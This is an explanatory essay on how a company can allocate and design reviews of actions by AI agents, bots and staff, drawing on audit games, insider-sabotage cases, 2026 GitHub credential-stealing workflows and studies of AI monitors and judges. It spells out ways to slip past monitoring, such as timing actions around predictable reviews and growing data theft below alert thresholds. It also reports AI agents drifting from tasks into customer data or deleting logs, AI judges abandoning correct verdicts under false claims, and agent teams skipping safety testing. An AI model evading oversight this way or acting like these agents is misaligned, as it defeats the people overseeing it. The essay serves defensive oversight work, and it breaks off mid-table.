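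Suppose the hospital audits a target with probability p. Let g₀ be the employee's benefit from a violation that escapes audit, g₁ the benefit from one that auditors find, and x the punishment. The employee can expect

p(g₁ − x) + (1 − p)g₀

Punishment can harm the hospital too, since heavy penalties can create a fearful workplace. Blocki and colleagues showed that, apart from some special cases, the best policy either leaves a target unaudited or audits it just enough to make it no more attractive than the employee's best option. The 5% and 53% split in the inspection game follows the same principle.

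Coverage that deters employees may not deter someone who attacks through a bot, because the punishment may be smaller. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if undetected and loses 9 if detected. Coverage of 10% then removes the expected profit, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. An employee who risks dismissal and prosecution may well face a penalty that large relative to the gain, but a thief in another country who uses a bot's stolen key may lose only the key.

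Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied a problem closer to choosing a role. In their model, people report a type, such as how much they have in savings, and receive a payment that depends on the report. They know in advance how often the authority audits each kind of report. Apart from a very small adjustment, the audit rate for report k in the near-optimal policies is

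[pay(k) − m] ÷ pen(k)

Here pay(k) is the payment for the report, pen(k) is the penalty for making it falsely, and m is what a liar can expect to gain under the policy. Reports that pay less than m get no audits, because lying for so little is not worthwhile.

If the penalty only takes back the payment, the inspection rate becomes 1 − m/pay(k). If we treat damage as the payment and set m to 0.47, the rate is 5% for bots and 53% for people, as in the inspection game. An attacker who uses the backup job's account is in effect making a false report, and the right amount of inspection depends on what the attacker could gain from that report.

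These models are simpler than a real monitoring system. The 2013 version allows only one audit. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several auditors who can each check only some of the possible violations, just as a database team may be unable to judge a code change. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) argues that audit games are a poor fit for security alerts because they assume the attacker knows the exact set of targets in advance, but nobody can predict each day's false alarms. That is a fair criticism of using the exact percentages, but it doesn't undermine the point that attackers respond to coverage.

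The same paper reports that rigid rules for handling alerts, such as investigating every high-priority alert before any lower-priority one, can significantly increase losses. A company that reviews bots "if there is time" is following this rule, and nobody reviews its bots on busy days.

### Dividing the reviews in practice

The company has to guard against both mistakes and attackers. Past rates are useful for guarding against mistakes but can be misleading about attackers. The company can address both by running automatic checks on every action, requiring a person to review the most dangerous ones, and sampling the rest at random.

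Automatic checks should cover every role, because they use almost no reviewer time. A program can compare the backup job's destination, timing and volume of data with the usual pattern, or confirm that a dependency update changes only a version number. But false alarms limit how many of these checks can alert a person. At this company, a check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm a day, so ten such checks could produce ten. The company could reserve alerts for the most reliable checks and use warnings from the others to make the sampler more likely to pick the action.

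Review should be mandatory for actions that could do great damage, whoever takes them. Examples are deleting backups, copying data to a new address, adding an unfamiliar package and changing the rules that protect the main branch. Reid and colleagues also sorted by action, and Tomašev and colleagues would go further by granting access for high-stakes tasks only as each one arises. A reviewer should see the action before it takes effect, and the company should classify it by its possible effects, not by the agent's description.

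Random sampling should cover everything else, at higher rates for roles that can do more damage. The company can tell everyone the rates, but nobody should be able to predict which actions the sampler will pick. The sampler should therefore choose only after the agent has submitted the action, using random numbers that the agent can neither read nor influence. If the company reviewed every tenth action, or reviewed only on Friday afternoons, an attacker could time harmful actions to avoid review.

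Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 actions could each do damage of 1, and the other 980 could each do at most 0.2. If the company spreads 100 reviews evenly, it inspects 10% of the dangerous actions, so the attacker chooses one of those and the worst-case loss is 0.90. If the company instead reviews all 20 dangerous actions and spreads the other 80 reviews evenly, it inspects about 8% of the remaining actions. The attacker then has to use one of these, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.18.

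Nearly all of that improvement comes from the mandatory reviews. Without sampling, the loss would be 0.20. But the game understates the value of sampling because it allows the attacker only one action. When sampling covers 8% of actions, an attacker who needs 20 small ones has only about an 18% chance of getting them all through. Sampling can also reveal a dangerous action that the company had wrongly classified as harmless.

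Random samples also let the company measure the base rate instead of assuming it. At 80 reviews a day, it would have 3,000 results in a little over five weeks. If all were clean, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the actions it sampled from had been harmful. This would be good evidence about ongoing mistakes but weak evidence about what attackers will do next.

Uniform checking requires no estimates of damage, and no team can argue for a lower rate by claiming that its agent is harmless. A company that has not yet worked out what its agents can reach could reasonably start there. But uniform checking allocates reviews according to how often each role acts, so a bot that makes 500 trivial changes a day gets far more attention than one that could delete every backup. Mandatory review of dangerous actions corrects this, but it delays work. If the list of those actions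 grows until it takes up all 100 reviews, no time is left for sampling.

### Signs of a bad allocation

A role with zero coverage, meaning nobody inspects its actions, is the clearest warning sign. Any harm it does goes unnoticed, and its clean record then becomes the reason for not inspecting it. Zero coverage can be right when reviews are scarce and other roles are more attractive to attack, but the company should be able to show the calculation and should record the decision in the exemption register.

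A role can also go without reviews by chance. At 5% coverage, a group of bots that takes 900 actions a day should get about 45 reviews, so a day with none almost certainly means the sampler is broken. A backup job that runs once a night has a 21% chance of going 30 nights without a review, but only a 1% chance of going 90. The company should therefore measure coverage of rarely used agents over a longer period. It should also measure each agent separately, because a 5% average across all bots could come entirely from reviews of the dependency-update bot's pull requests.

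Another useful test is to multiply each role's possible damage by the share of its actions that nobody reviews. If the result is 0.48 for bots and 0.20 for people, moving some reviews from people to bots would reduce the worst-case loss. The company should repeat the calculation whenever a role gains a new permission. If an agent gains access to the customer database and its review coverage stays the same, that coverage probably reflects the agent's old job.

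Finally, reviewers may skip the random sample when mandatory reviews pile up, even though the written policy sets it at 8%. The company can check by comparing the number of actions the sampler picked with the number reviewers opened.

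## Judging a routine-looking action by its effect and its reason

When sampling or mandatory review sends an action to a reviewer, the reviewer still has to decide whether it is harmful. The agent's job title helps little, because a thief and an honest administrator can both describe their actions as maintenance. Several cases involving trusted employees show what a reviewer could check instead.

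### Insiders with routine jobs

In February 2014 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Edward Snowden had used a web crawler to copy secret files while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). A web crawler is a program that follows links and copies what it finds. According to Scripps News's summary of the story, NSA officials had challenged Snowden more than once. He apparently gave the legitimate-sounding explanation that a system administrator's job included routine maintenance, such as backing up files and moving information.

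The newspaper's sources were anonymous, as Time noted, and worked for a government that was prosecuting Snowden. In a reply quoted by Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Take NSA Docs* (2014), Snowden called it "ironic" that officials were leaking classified information to discredit someone for leaking classified information, and accused them of misinforming the public. According to an extract from the Times in La Quadrature du Net's *Snowden Used Low-Cost Tool to Best N.S.A*, the reply did not specifically address the officials' theory, so it neither confirmed nor denied the maintenance explanation.

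In Senate testimony reported in MPR News' *NSA* (2014), James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Snowden's job involved working across many databases and that Snowden was good at "staying below the radar".

If the officials were right, the explanation worked because it accurately described the job. It did not establish whether anyone had asked for these particular files to be copied, which a work order could have settled. The copying was also unusual. In The Durango Herald's version of the story, one official called it "quite automated", and officials could not explain why a crawler on a secret network had not aroused suspicion. The NSA's chief technologist told WGBH (2013) that the agency had since restricted the use of removable storage to areas under two-person control.

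*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers many more cases, 49 acts of sabotage between 1996 and 2002. In each, a current or former employee or contractor attacked an organisation in a critical sector such as banking or telecommunications. The researchers worked for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, then used case records and interviews to work backwards from the damage to the moment the insider first considered it.

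Of these insiders, 86% had technical jobs. When hired, 57% received system administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access. Only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked.

People discovered most of the attacks through the damage they caused. They noticed 63% because of an irregularity in a system or its data and 42% because a system failed, with some overlap. People outside the security staff, such as customers and supervisors, detected 71%. System logs helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases, but usually only after the harm was done. The methods were often too ordinary to stand out, since 61% of the insiders used only simple means such as normal user commands.

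An administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the company's critical software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the administrator was dismissed, hidden code deleted the software. The company put its losses above $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Consolidating servers and handling tapes are normal work for an administrator, but here the two actions together left the company with one copy of its software and no way to recover it. Someone who checked what each action changed could have noticed this before the deletion.

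Keeney and colleagues sampled only known attackers and did not count the administrators who did no harm, so their study cannot show how risky a role is. About 28 of the 49 insiders started with administrator access. That is one known saboteur in about 3,600 administrators if the sectors employed 100,000 of them in those years, or one in about 36,000 if they employed a million. The researchers also warned that organisations often keep such incidents quiet. Attacks that break something are more likely to be discovered, so the sample probably contains too few of the less visible ones.

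In a more recent case, a US jury convicted Davis Lu, a software developer, in March 2025 of damaging an employer's computers. According to the Justice Department, Lu had planted code that checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's directory and would lock out all other users if it was not. The code took effect when the company ended Lu's access in September 2019, and it affected thousands of users.

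Legitimate software often checks whether an account is active, so a reviewer who skimmed Lu's code might have seen nothing odd. A reviewer who asked what the code would do when the check failed could have seen that it made everyone's ability to log in depend on whether the company still employed one developer, which no business needs.

### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions for a reviewer to ask about any action, whoever takes it:

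1. What does it change?
2. Does the job need that change?
3. Does independent evidence, meaning a record the agent could not have written or altered, support the stated reason?
4. Can someone undo it?

The first question can be hard to answer because a report that an action succeeded may not describe its effect. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that modify engineering designs. In one example, an agent has to widen the channels in a battery's cooling plate. The design program reports that it saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide, so the reviewer has to inspect the design itself. Similarly, a backup job may report "completed", but only a trial restoration shows that the backup works.

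Wang and colleagues also give a rule for deciding from incomplete answers. V is the set of rules that reliable observations show an action has broken, and U is the set of facts that the decision requires but nobody has established.

- If V is not empty, reject the action.
- If V is empty but U is not, hold it until someone establishes the missing facts.
- If both are empty and the action meets its own requirements, allow it.

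The rule prevents a reviewer from treating a lack of evidence as a good sign. In their tests, prototype software let through none of 29 hazardous changes. They describe this as a check that the software follows its specification on a fixed set of cases, not as an estimate of how safe it would be in use.

The fourth question helps determine which facts belong in U. The reviewer can allow an agent's label on a bug report and investigate later, because someone can correct a wrong label in seconds. But the reviewer needs the facts before allowing an agent to delete the oldest backups.

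### A backup job and a log collector

Suppose a company's backup job copies a folder of payroll files for the first time one night. The reason recorded in its log is "scheduled backup".

The copy leaves the payroll files unchanged but creates a second set off site, where anyone who can read the backups can read people's salaries. The job is meant to back up databases, and this folder is not a database, although somebody may have decided to back it up too. The log entry is not independent evidence because the job wrote it. An approved change to the job's settings would be independent evidence, but the reviewer finds none. Someone can delete the copies in the morning if they are going to the company's usual storage, but that may be too late if they are going anywhere else.

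If the destination is the usual one, the reviewer has found no broken rule but doesn't know who asked for the copy, so the decision is to **hold**. The hold should cover only the payroll folder, because stopping the whole job would leave the company without that night's database backup. In the morning the reviewer can ask the payroll manager, using contact details from the company directory rather than the job's log. If the manager requested the copy, it can go ahead. If nobody did, the reviewer should reject it and find out who changed the job.

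The log collector then requests a restart of the payment service on one server, giving as its reason that the service has stopped producing logs. A restart would stop customers from paying for about a minute, and any interrupted payments might be lost. It could also erase evidence of an intrusion held only in the server's memory. A separate health monitor shows that the payment service is running and writing logs to disk as usual, so the fault must be in the collector. Gathering logs also doesn't normally require restarting the programs that write them. The reviewer should reject the request because the stated reason is false and the collector's job does not need the restart.

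By contrast, the reviewer can **allow** the collector to restart its own program, and nothing else, when it needs a restart to load settings that an engineer has changed. The repository records the engineer's approval, and the server keeps its logs on disk until the collector is running again.

Ideally, the collector would not have permission to restart the payment service, and the request would never reach a reviewer.

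### Baselines of normal behaviour

Software can partly answer the first two questions by comparing an action with a behavioural baseline, a record of what an agent normally does. A baseline of network addresses exposed the tj-actions attack, even though the attacker used a genuine token.

Baselines are especially useful when attackers bring no malicious software of their own. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, published by CISA and partner agencies in February 2024, covers attackers who use administrative tools already installed on a system. Administrators use the same tools every day, so finding one running doesn't prove an attack. The agencies recommend keeping detailed logs, establishing baselines for users, administrators and applications, and continuously comparing new activity with them. The comparison can reveal an attacker who runs the same tool as an administrator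 but at a different hour or on a different server.

Alerting on unusual activity does not work if the harmful action closely resembles a normal one. Suppose a backup job usually copies 200 GB a night, and an alert goes off when it copies over 10% more than its average for the previous seven nights. A thief who controls the job could add 15 GB of customer records each night without setting off the alert, and would have 60 GB after four nights.

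*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which AI agents use only legitimate tools but depart from their assigned task, for example to steal data or delete logs. It tests nine ways of scoring single steps in records of such agents, such as how uncertain a language model was about the step or how well earlier events explained it. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a harmful case scores as more suspicious than a harmless one, for which guessing gives 50%. The best of the nine reached 73%, and one measure of uncertainty stayed between 47% and 56%. None of the nine uses a baseline of the particular agent's past behaviour, so a good baseline might do better. Still, the results show that a single step reveals little when each step looks legitimate.

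Baselines also fail when normal work changes. If the company buys a competitor and its databases double in size, the backup job will set off an alert although nothing is wrong. Letting the baseline adjust automatically reduces such false alarms, but it also lets an attacker change the baseline gradually. If the job copies 2% more each night, it never exceeds the seven-night average by more than about 8%, so the 10% rule triggers no alert while the volume doubles in five weeks.

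A better check would compare the amount copied with the size of the databases the job is supposed to copy. In this example, it would expose the thief's extra 15 GB and the gradual increase, without raising a false alarm after the acquisition. Whoever sets up the check has to know what the job is for, which a record of past behaviour does not show. Where no such comparison is available, the company can require an approved change that explains the difference before it updates the baseline. That takes more work, and someone has to keep the change records accurate.

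### The workflow campaigns of late 2026

In autumn 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to add harmful workflows to thousands of repositories. Developers often add and edit workflow files, usually for ordinary reasons. But a workflow can often read the repository's secrets, which are the passwords and keys that CI uses, so a change to one deserves more attention than it might seem to need.

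The attackers behind GhostAction named their workflow "Security Audit" or "GitHub Actions Security". The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports that the campaign tried to extract 3,174 secrets during a surge on 8 and 9 October. The workflow searched a project's code and history for keys, as a real security audit might, but it sent them to an outside address, which an audit has no need to do.

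*Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one developer's hijacked account added the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Anyone reviewing a single repository would have missed this pattern and seen only one new file, apparently from its usual maintainer.

The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes how the same attackers hid a credential-stealing program in what looked like a font. A font file tells a computer how to draw letters, so a project that uses one never needs to run it as a program.

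McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, describe a separate campaign that began in September. Its workflow was called "sync-check" and the commit message was "ci: sync config", but the workflow wrote the repository's secrets into its own log and synchronised nothing. The attacker downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the record of the run seconds later. Because the secrets never went to an unfamiliar server, a baseline of network addresses would have missed the theft. Reading the workflow file would have exposed it, since synchronising settings does not require printing every secret.

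The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) describes another attack, in November. The attacker first opened pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to find out which repositories each hijacked account could change. In many of the repositories that received the harmful code, the attacker added about 1,500 lines to an existing workflow and described the change as "ci: refresh build cache", which should take a few lines at most. The code ran in at least 1,806 repositories.

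The attacker usually reversed the change within minutes and deleted the logs. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* notes how little trace this left. The fourth question has to be about the effect and not the file, because restoring the workflow did not recover the stolen secrets, which their owners had to replace.

GitHub already had a version of the hold decision in place. On 28 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would pause workflow runs it identified as potentially malicious until someone with write access approved them. Approval requires a logged-in web session, so an attacker with only a stolen token cannot give it. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that each project must still decide who reviews these runs and what evidence to require.

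All the public Gheist runs that McCarthy and Ramati checked were on hold, and none had executed. But the protection does not cover private repositories, where they found that the attack had succeeded. GitHub did not start blocking GhostAction's workflow until 9 October, when its biggest wave was already under way. The November code ran in public repositories more than three months after the protection began, probably because GitHub did not identify those runs as suspicious. Because a hold stops only actions that have been flagged, a company could instead require a person to approve every workflow change that gains access to secrets or alters what happens to them.

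### Tracking an AI agent's role, goal and evidence

In these campaigns, a reviewer could have found the harm in one file. An AI agent can also go wrong gradually. Suppose the company asks the triage agent to label a crash report. The agent reads the report, checks the relevant code, opens the server settings to confirm the cause, and then searches customer records to see who was affected. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but labelling a report does not require reading customer records.

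He and colleagues designed a monitor for this kind of drift. It checks whether the agent is still within its role, pursuing its assigned goal, and acting on evidence from the task or its own observations. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the task and lists what the agent must accomplish and what would prove that each part is complete. After every step, the model fills in a structured form, including whether the step fits the role and what evidence supports it.

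Fixed formulas do the rest. They turn the form into three scores between 0 and 1, where r measures departure from the role, g from the goal and e from the evidence. The total for a step is

u = αᵣr + α_g g + αₑe + 0.25φ

The three weights, α, add up to 1. The last term, φ, is zero unless all three scores exceed 0.4, in which case it is the geometric mean of (r − 0.4)/0.6, (g − 0.4)/0.6 and (e − 0.4)/0.6. If all three scores are 0.7, φ is 0.5 and u is 0.825. If one of them falls to 0.3, φ is zero. The term therefore raises u when moderate departures occur together.

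The monitor also keeps a running total:

new total = γ × old total + u

Here γ sets how much of the old total carries over. The monitor can raise an alarm when either u or the running total crosses a threshold, so a series of small departures can trigger an alarm even if no single step would. Because the formulas are fixed, a reviewer can trace an alarm back to the answers that caused it, though those answers come from a language model and may be wrong.

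The researchers tested the monitor on 248 records of agents doing desktop computer tasks, analysing financial documents or querying medical records. The agents stayed on task in 80 of them and drifted from it in 81. The other 87 showed what the researchers call pseudo-consistency, where the agent appeared to stay on task but left work unfinished, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the job was done.

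They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems the monitor catches. With either of the two larger language models they tried, the monitor scored above 93% for drift in every type of task. It also left at least 95.8% of the harmless records unflagged.

It was much less reliable on pseudo-consistency. Across the combinations of task and language model, the median score was 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 98.4%. The best result came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the job is finished, so any further actions stand out. In financial and medical work, an agent that keeps rereading documents may be careful or making no progress, and the record often doesn't show which. He and colleagues argue that changing the alarm threshold cannot solve this, because the necessary evidence is missing.

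This gives some reason for optimism about infrastructure agents, because their work often has visible results, such as whether a backup restores or a server runs the new version. But none of the test tasks involved maintaining infrastructure, so the monitor's performance on such work is unknown.

The drift results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. The researchers built their drift cases around the same three categories that the monitor scores, which gives it an advantage over monitors designed for other purposes. The records averaged only about eight steps, which is short for a method intended for long tasks. Drift was also as common as good behaviour in the comparison. If instead one task in 1,000 drifted, and the monitor caught 95% of those but raised a false alarm on 4.2% of the others, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

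The monitor also measures how far an agent departs from its task, not how much damage it does. It may raise an alarm when an agent harmlessly reads one unnecessary file, but it could miss an agent copying the whole customer database if someone with a stolen account assigned that task. An alarm is therefore a better reason to hold an action than to reject it, and a lack of alarms does not show that whoever assigned the task had the right to do so.

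## Choosing reviewers and testing whether role labels sway them

A reviewer can ask the right questions about an action and still miss the harm. People overlook problems they rarely see, and AI reviewers can abandon a correct verdict because of one misleading sentence. So a company needs to measure how much harm its reviewers miss, and whether a label such as "maintenance bot" makes them miss more.

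### Why people miss rare harm

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers.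 In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because it should have been higher with apparently real patients.

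Even rarer targets may be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Harmful actions by infrastructure agents could be even rarer. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, someone who inspects 100 a day will see a harmful one about every 1,000 working days, or four years.

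Reading a log or a code change is a different task from searching a picture, so these miss rates may not carry over. But the effect also appears in email security, where attacks are more likely to succeed if they make up only 1% of a person's messages.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes develop a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly.

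Making people search more thoroughly has rarely solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet viewed did not help, and a forced delay before answering did not remove the effect. Recording people on video improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. A review screen that makes people wait ten seconds before they can approve is therefore unlikely to help much.

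### Planted test actions

Becker and colleagues did find a way to help students search for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all had one, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising noticeably more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from Ts seeming more common, not from the feedback alone.

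A company could copy this by planting imitations of harmful actions among the real actions its reviewers check, but the benefit may require many imitations. The extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and few companies could give that much of their reviewers' time to imitations. The imitations also have to resemble the real harmful actions. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Reviewers who see only planted database thefts may get no better at noticing a harmful workflow file.

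Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people read every image.

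Even when planted actions are too rare to improve reviewers' attention, they show how much reviewers miss. None of the radiologists in the mammogram study reported recognising a planted case. The researchers kept those cases out of the hospital's official results and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A company should likewise ensure that a planted action cannot run even if a reviewer approves it.

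A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a team misses 15 of 50 planted actions, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. Results for individual reviewers take longer to collect, but they can help a company decide who should review what. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that some people are predictably better at spotting rare targets, so test scores may be a better guide than seniority.

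### Relying on earlier checks

Automation complacency is the tendency to check less carefully because an automated system usually gets things right. Automation can also worsen the low-prevalence effect. A filter that removes nine attacks in ten makes attacks rarer among the items that reviewers see, so reviewers are more likely to miss those that remain.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a way to measure complacency. Analysts sort emails into malicious and harmless, and only some of the analysts know an AI agent's verdict on each one. The researchers compare the groups separately on the emails the agent judged correctly and those it misjudged. If the analysts who know the verdicts do worse than the others on the misjudged emails, they are relying on the agent too much. A company can run the same comparison with planted actions that its automatic checks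 wrongly pass.

Labels don't always make people less careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four pull requests. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one. Participants spent longer on labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews.

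The label "AI-generated" probably makes reviewers more suspicious, while "maintenance bot" probably makes them more trusting. The experiment shows that a label can change how people review, but it doesn't show what effect a reassuring label would have.

### What AI reviewers make of the information around an action

An AI reviewer can read all of a day's actions, including the ones people have no time for, but it can still miss harmful actions when they are rare. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested three older, smaller language models and found that they caught less of the harmful content when it made up a smaller share of a long text. Giving the models one sentence at a time made them label too many sentences harmful. A company that gives an AI reviewer a whole day's log at once should compare the results with those from reviewing the log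 in shorter pieces.

Tools for inspecting the system help less than one might expect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models as judges of whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges had the full record of each task and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed a task three times, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

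That sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent.

In 67% to 75% of these harmful changes by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then gave the verdict the false expert had suggested. These models changed their verdicts slightly more often when they took more investigative steps, possibly because hard cases both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

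A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. If role labels work the same way, the bare name "backup job" may matter less than a log entry that reads "routine backup, already checked". On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. A maintenance label would push reviewers towards approval, the direction in which false claims usually had less effect.

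*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied job titles more directly. Two AI agents spent 12 turns discussing which of two pieces of writing was better. One had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative roles, such as judge, mentor or expert. In one set of discussions with GPT-4o, the public agent's agreement with the other agent's opening position rose by about 7 percentage points by turn four when the other agent had an expert title or a respected role such as mentor. It rose by about 3 points when the title was based on formal position, such as judge or foreman.

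Any two agents may agree more as they talk, so the differences between roles are more informative than the overall rise in agreement. The public agent did not follow an authority that took no clear position. Choi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are old by late-2026 standards, on a task with no right answer.

Labels about who did the work can also sway AI reviewers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models rate sets of story ingredients, such as events and characters, on a seven-point scale. The same set scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when labeled as the judge's "own selection" than when labeled as another language model's. Who had really chosen the set made no significant difference. Judging story ideas is subjective, so labels probably have more influence there than they would in a review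 of a deleted backup. Still, a company has no reason to tell an AI reviewer that the action under review was taken by the same model as the reviewer.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing role labels in security work. The researchers gave eight AI models identical code and changed only the description of its author, for example from a newly hired junior developer to a principal security engineer. Their measure of susceptibility, based on how much detection and false alarms changed between the two descriptions, averaged 18.4%. Most models flagged less code when the author sounded senior, but some flagged more.

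The descriptions changed how readily the models flagged code, but didn't make them better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. When a model changed its verdict to "vulnerable", it often could not identify the flaw. The wording of the task had a larger effect than the description of the author, with an average susceptibility of 33.2%. A company should therefore settle a reviewer's instructions before testing how it responds to labels.

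*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment with 100 samples, in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading AI models.

No published study seems to have tested how a mundane label such as "maintenance bot" affects AI reviewers. The evidence is indirect, and comes from labels that suggest expertise, seniority or authorship, or from false reports of an earlier verdict. Reviewers may respond differently to a routine role, because it suggests that there is nothing to find, whereas an expert's opinion is a reason to believe a particular claim.

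Averages across models are also a poor guide to any one reviewer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six AI judges rated the same answers with and without seeing other people's supposed opinions. The opinions changed the ratings in opposite directions for different judges, so a company has to test the reviewer it uses.

### Agents that check other agents

Even without a label, an AI reviewer that remembers an agent's past work may come to check that agent less. Chen (2026) measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a game where four agents needed a four-part password to escape. Each agent knew one part and could pay a coin to check another. Submitting a wrong password or waiting too long was fatal. Chen scripted one agent to control its reliability.

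When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models tested cut their checks by roughly 60–85%, compared with copies that kept no memory between games. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks a game with memory and 4.9 without it. When the scripted agent failed in the first game and then behaved perfectly, Opus made 2.1 checks a game, still less than half as many as without memory.

Models that developed trust did better in this game, and the one that never did nearly always died because nobody had acted in time. But the scripted agent gained nothing by building a good record before failing, whereas someone who takes over a trusted infrastructure agent benefits from its whole history. An AI reviewer should therefore start each review with no memory of earlier reviews of that agent. The company can consider an agent's record when deciding how many of its actions to review.

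Adding more reviewing agents may not help if each one checks only part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents.

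Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and for one coder to be responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file.

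The explanation is plausible but not settled. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the same three behaviours explained less of the differences. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour also knew how each run had turned out. It had to support its labels with quotations, but the false-expert experiment gives reason to worry that knowing the outcomes influenced those labels. All the models came from Anthropic.

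At the imaginary company, a change may go through CI tests, an AI reviewer and an engineer without anyone checking its overall effect, because each reviewer assumes another check covers it. The risk is greater if agents can submit approvals. The company should make one reviewer responsible for assessing the effect of the whole change and give that reviewer the power to block it.

### A label-swap test

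A company can check whether role labels sway its reviewers by showing them the same harmful test action under two labels, such as the neutral "service account" and "maintenance bot". Everything else must stay the same, including the order of the evidence and the reviewer's instructions.

Suppose an AI reviewer assesses 200 harmful actions under both labels, in separate sessions, with these invented results:

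| | Flagged as "maintenance bot" | Not flagged as "maintenance bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as "service account"** | 120 | 30 |
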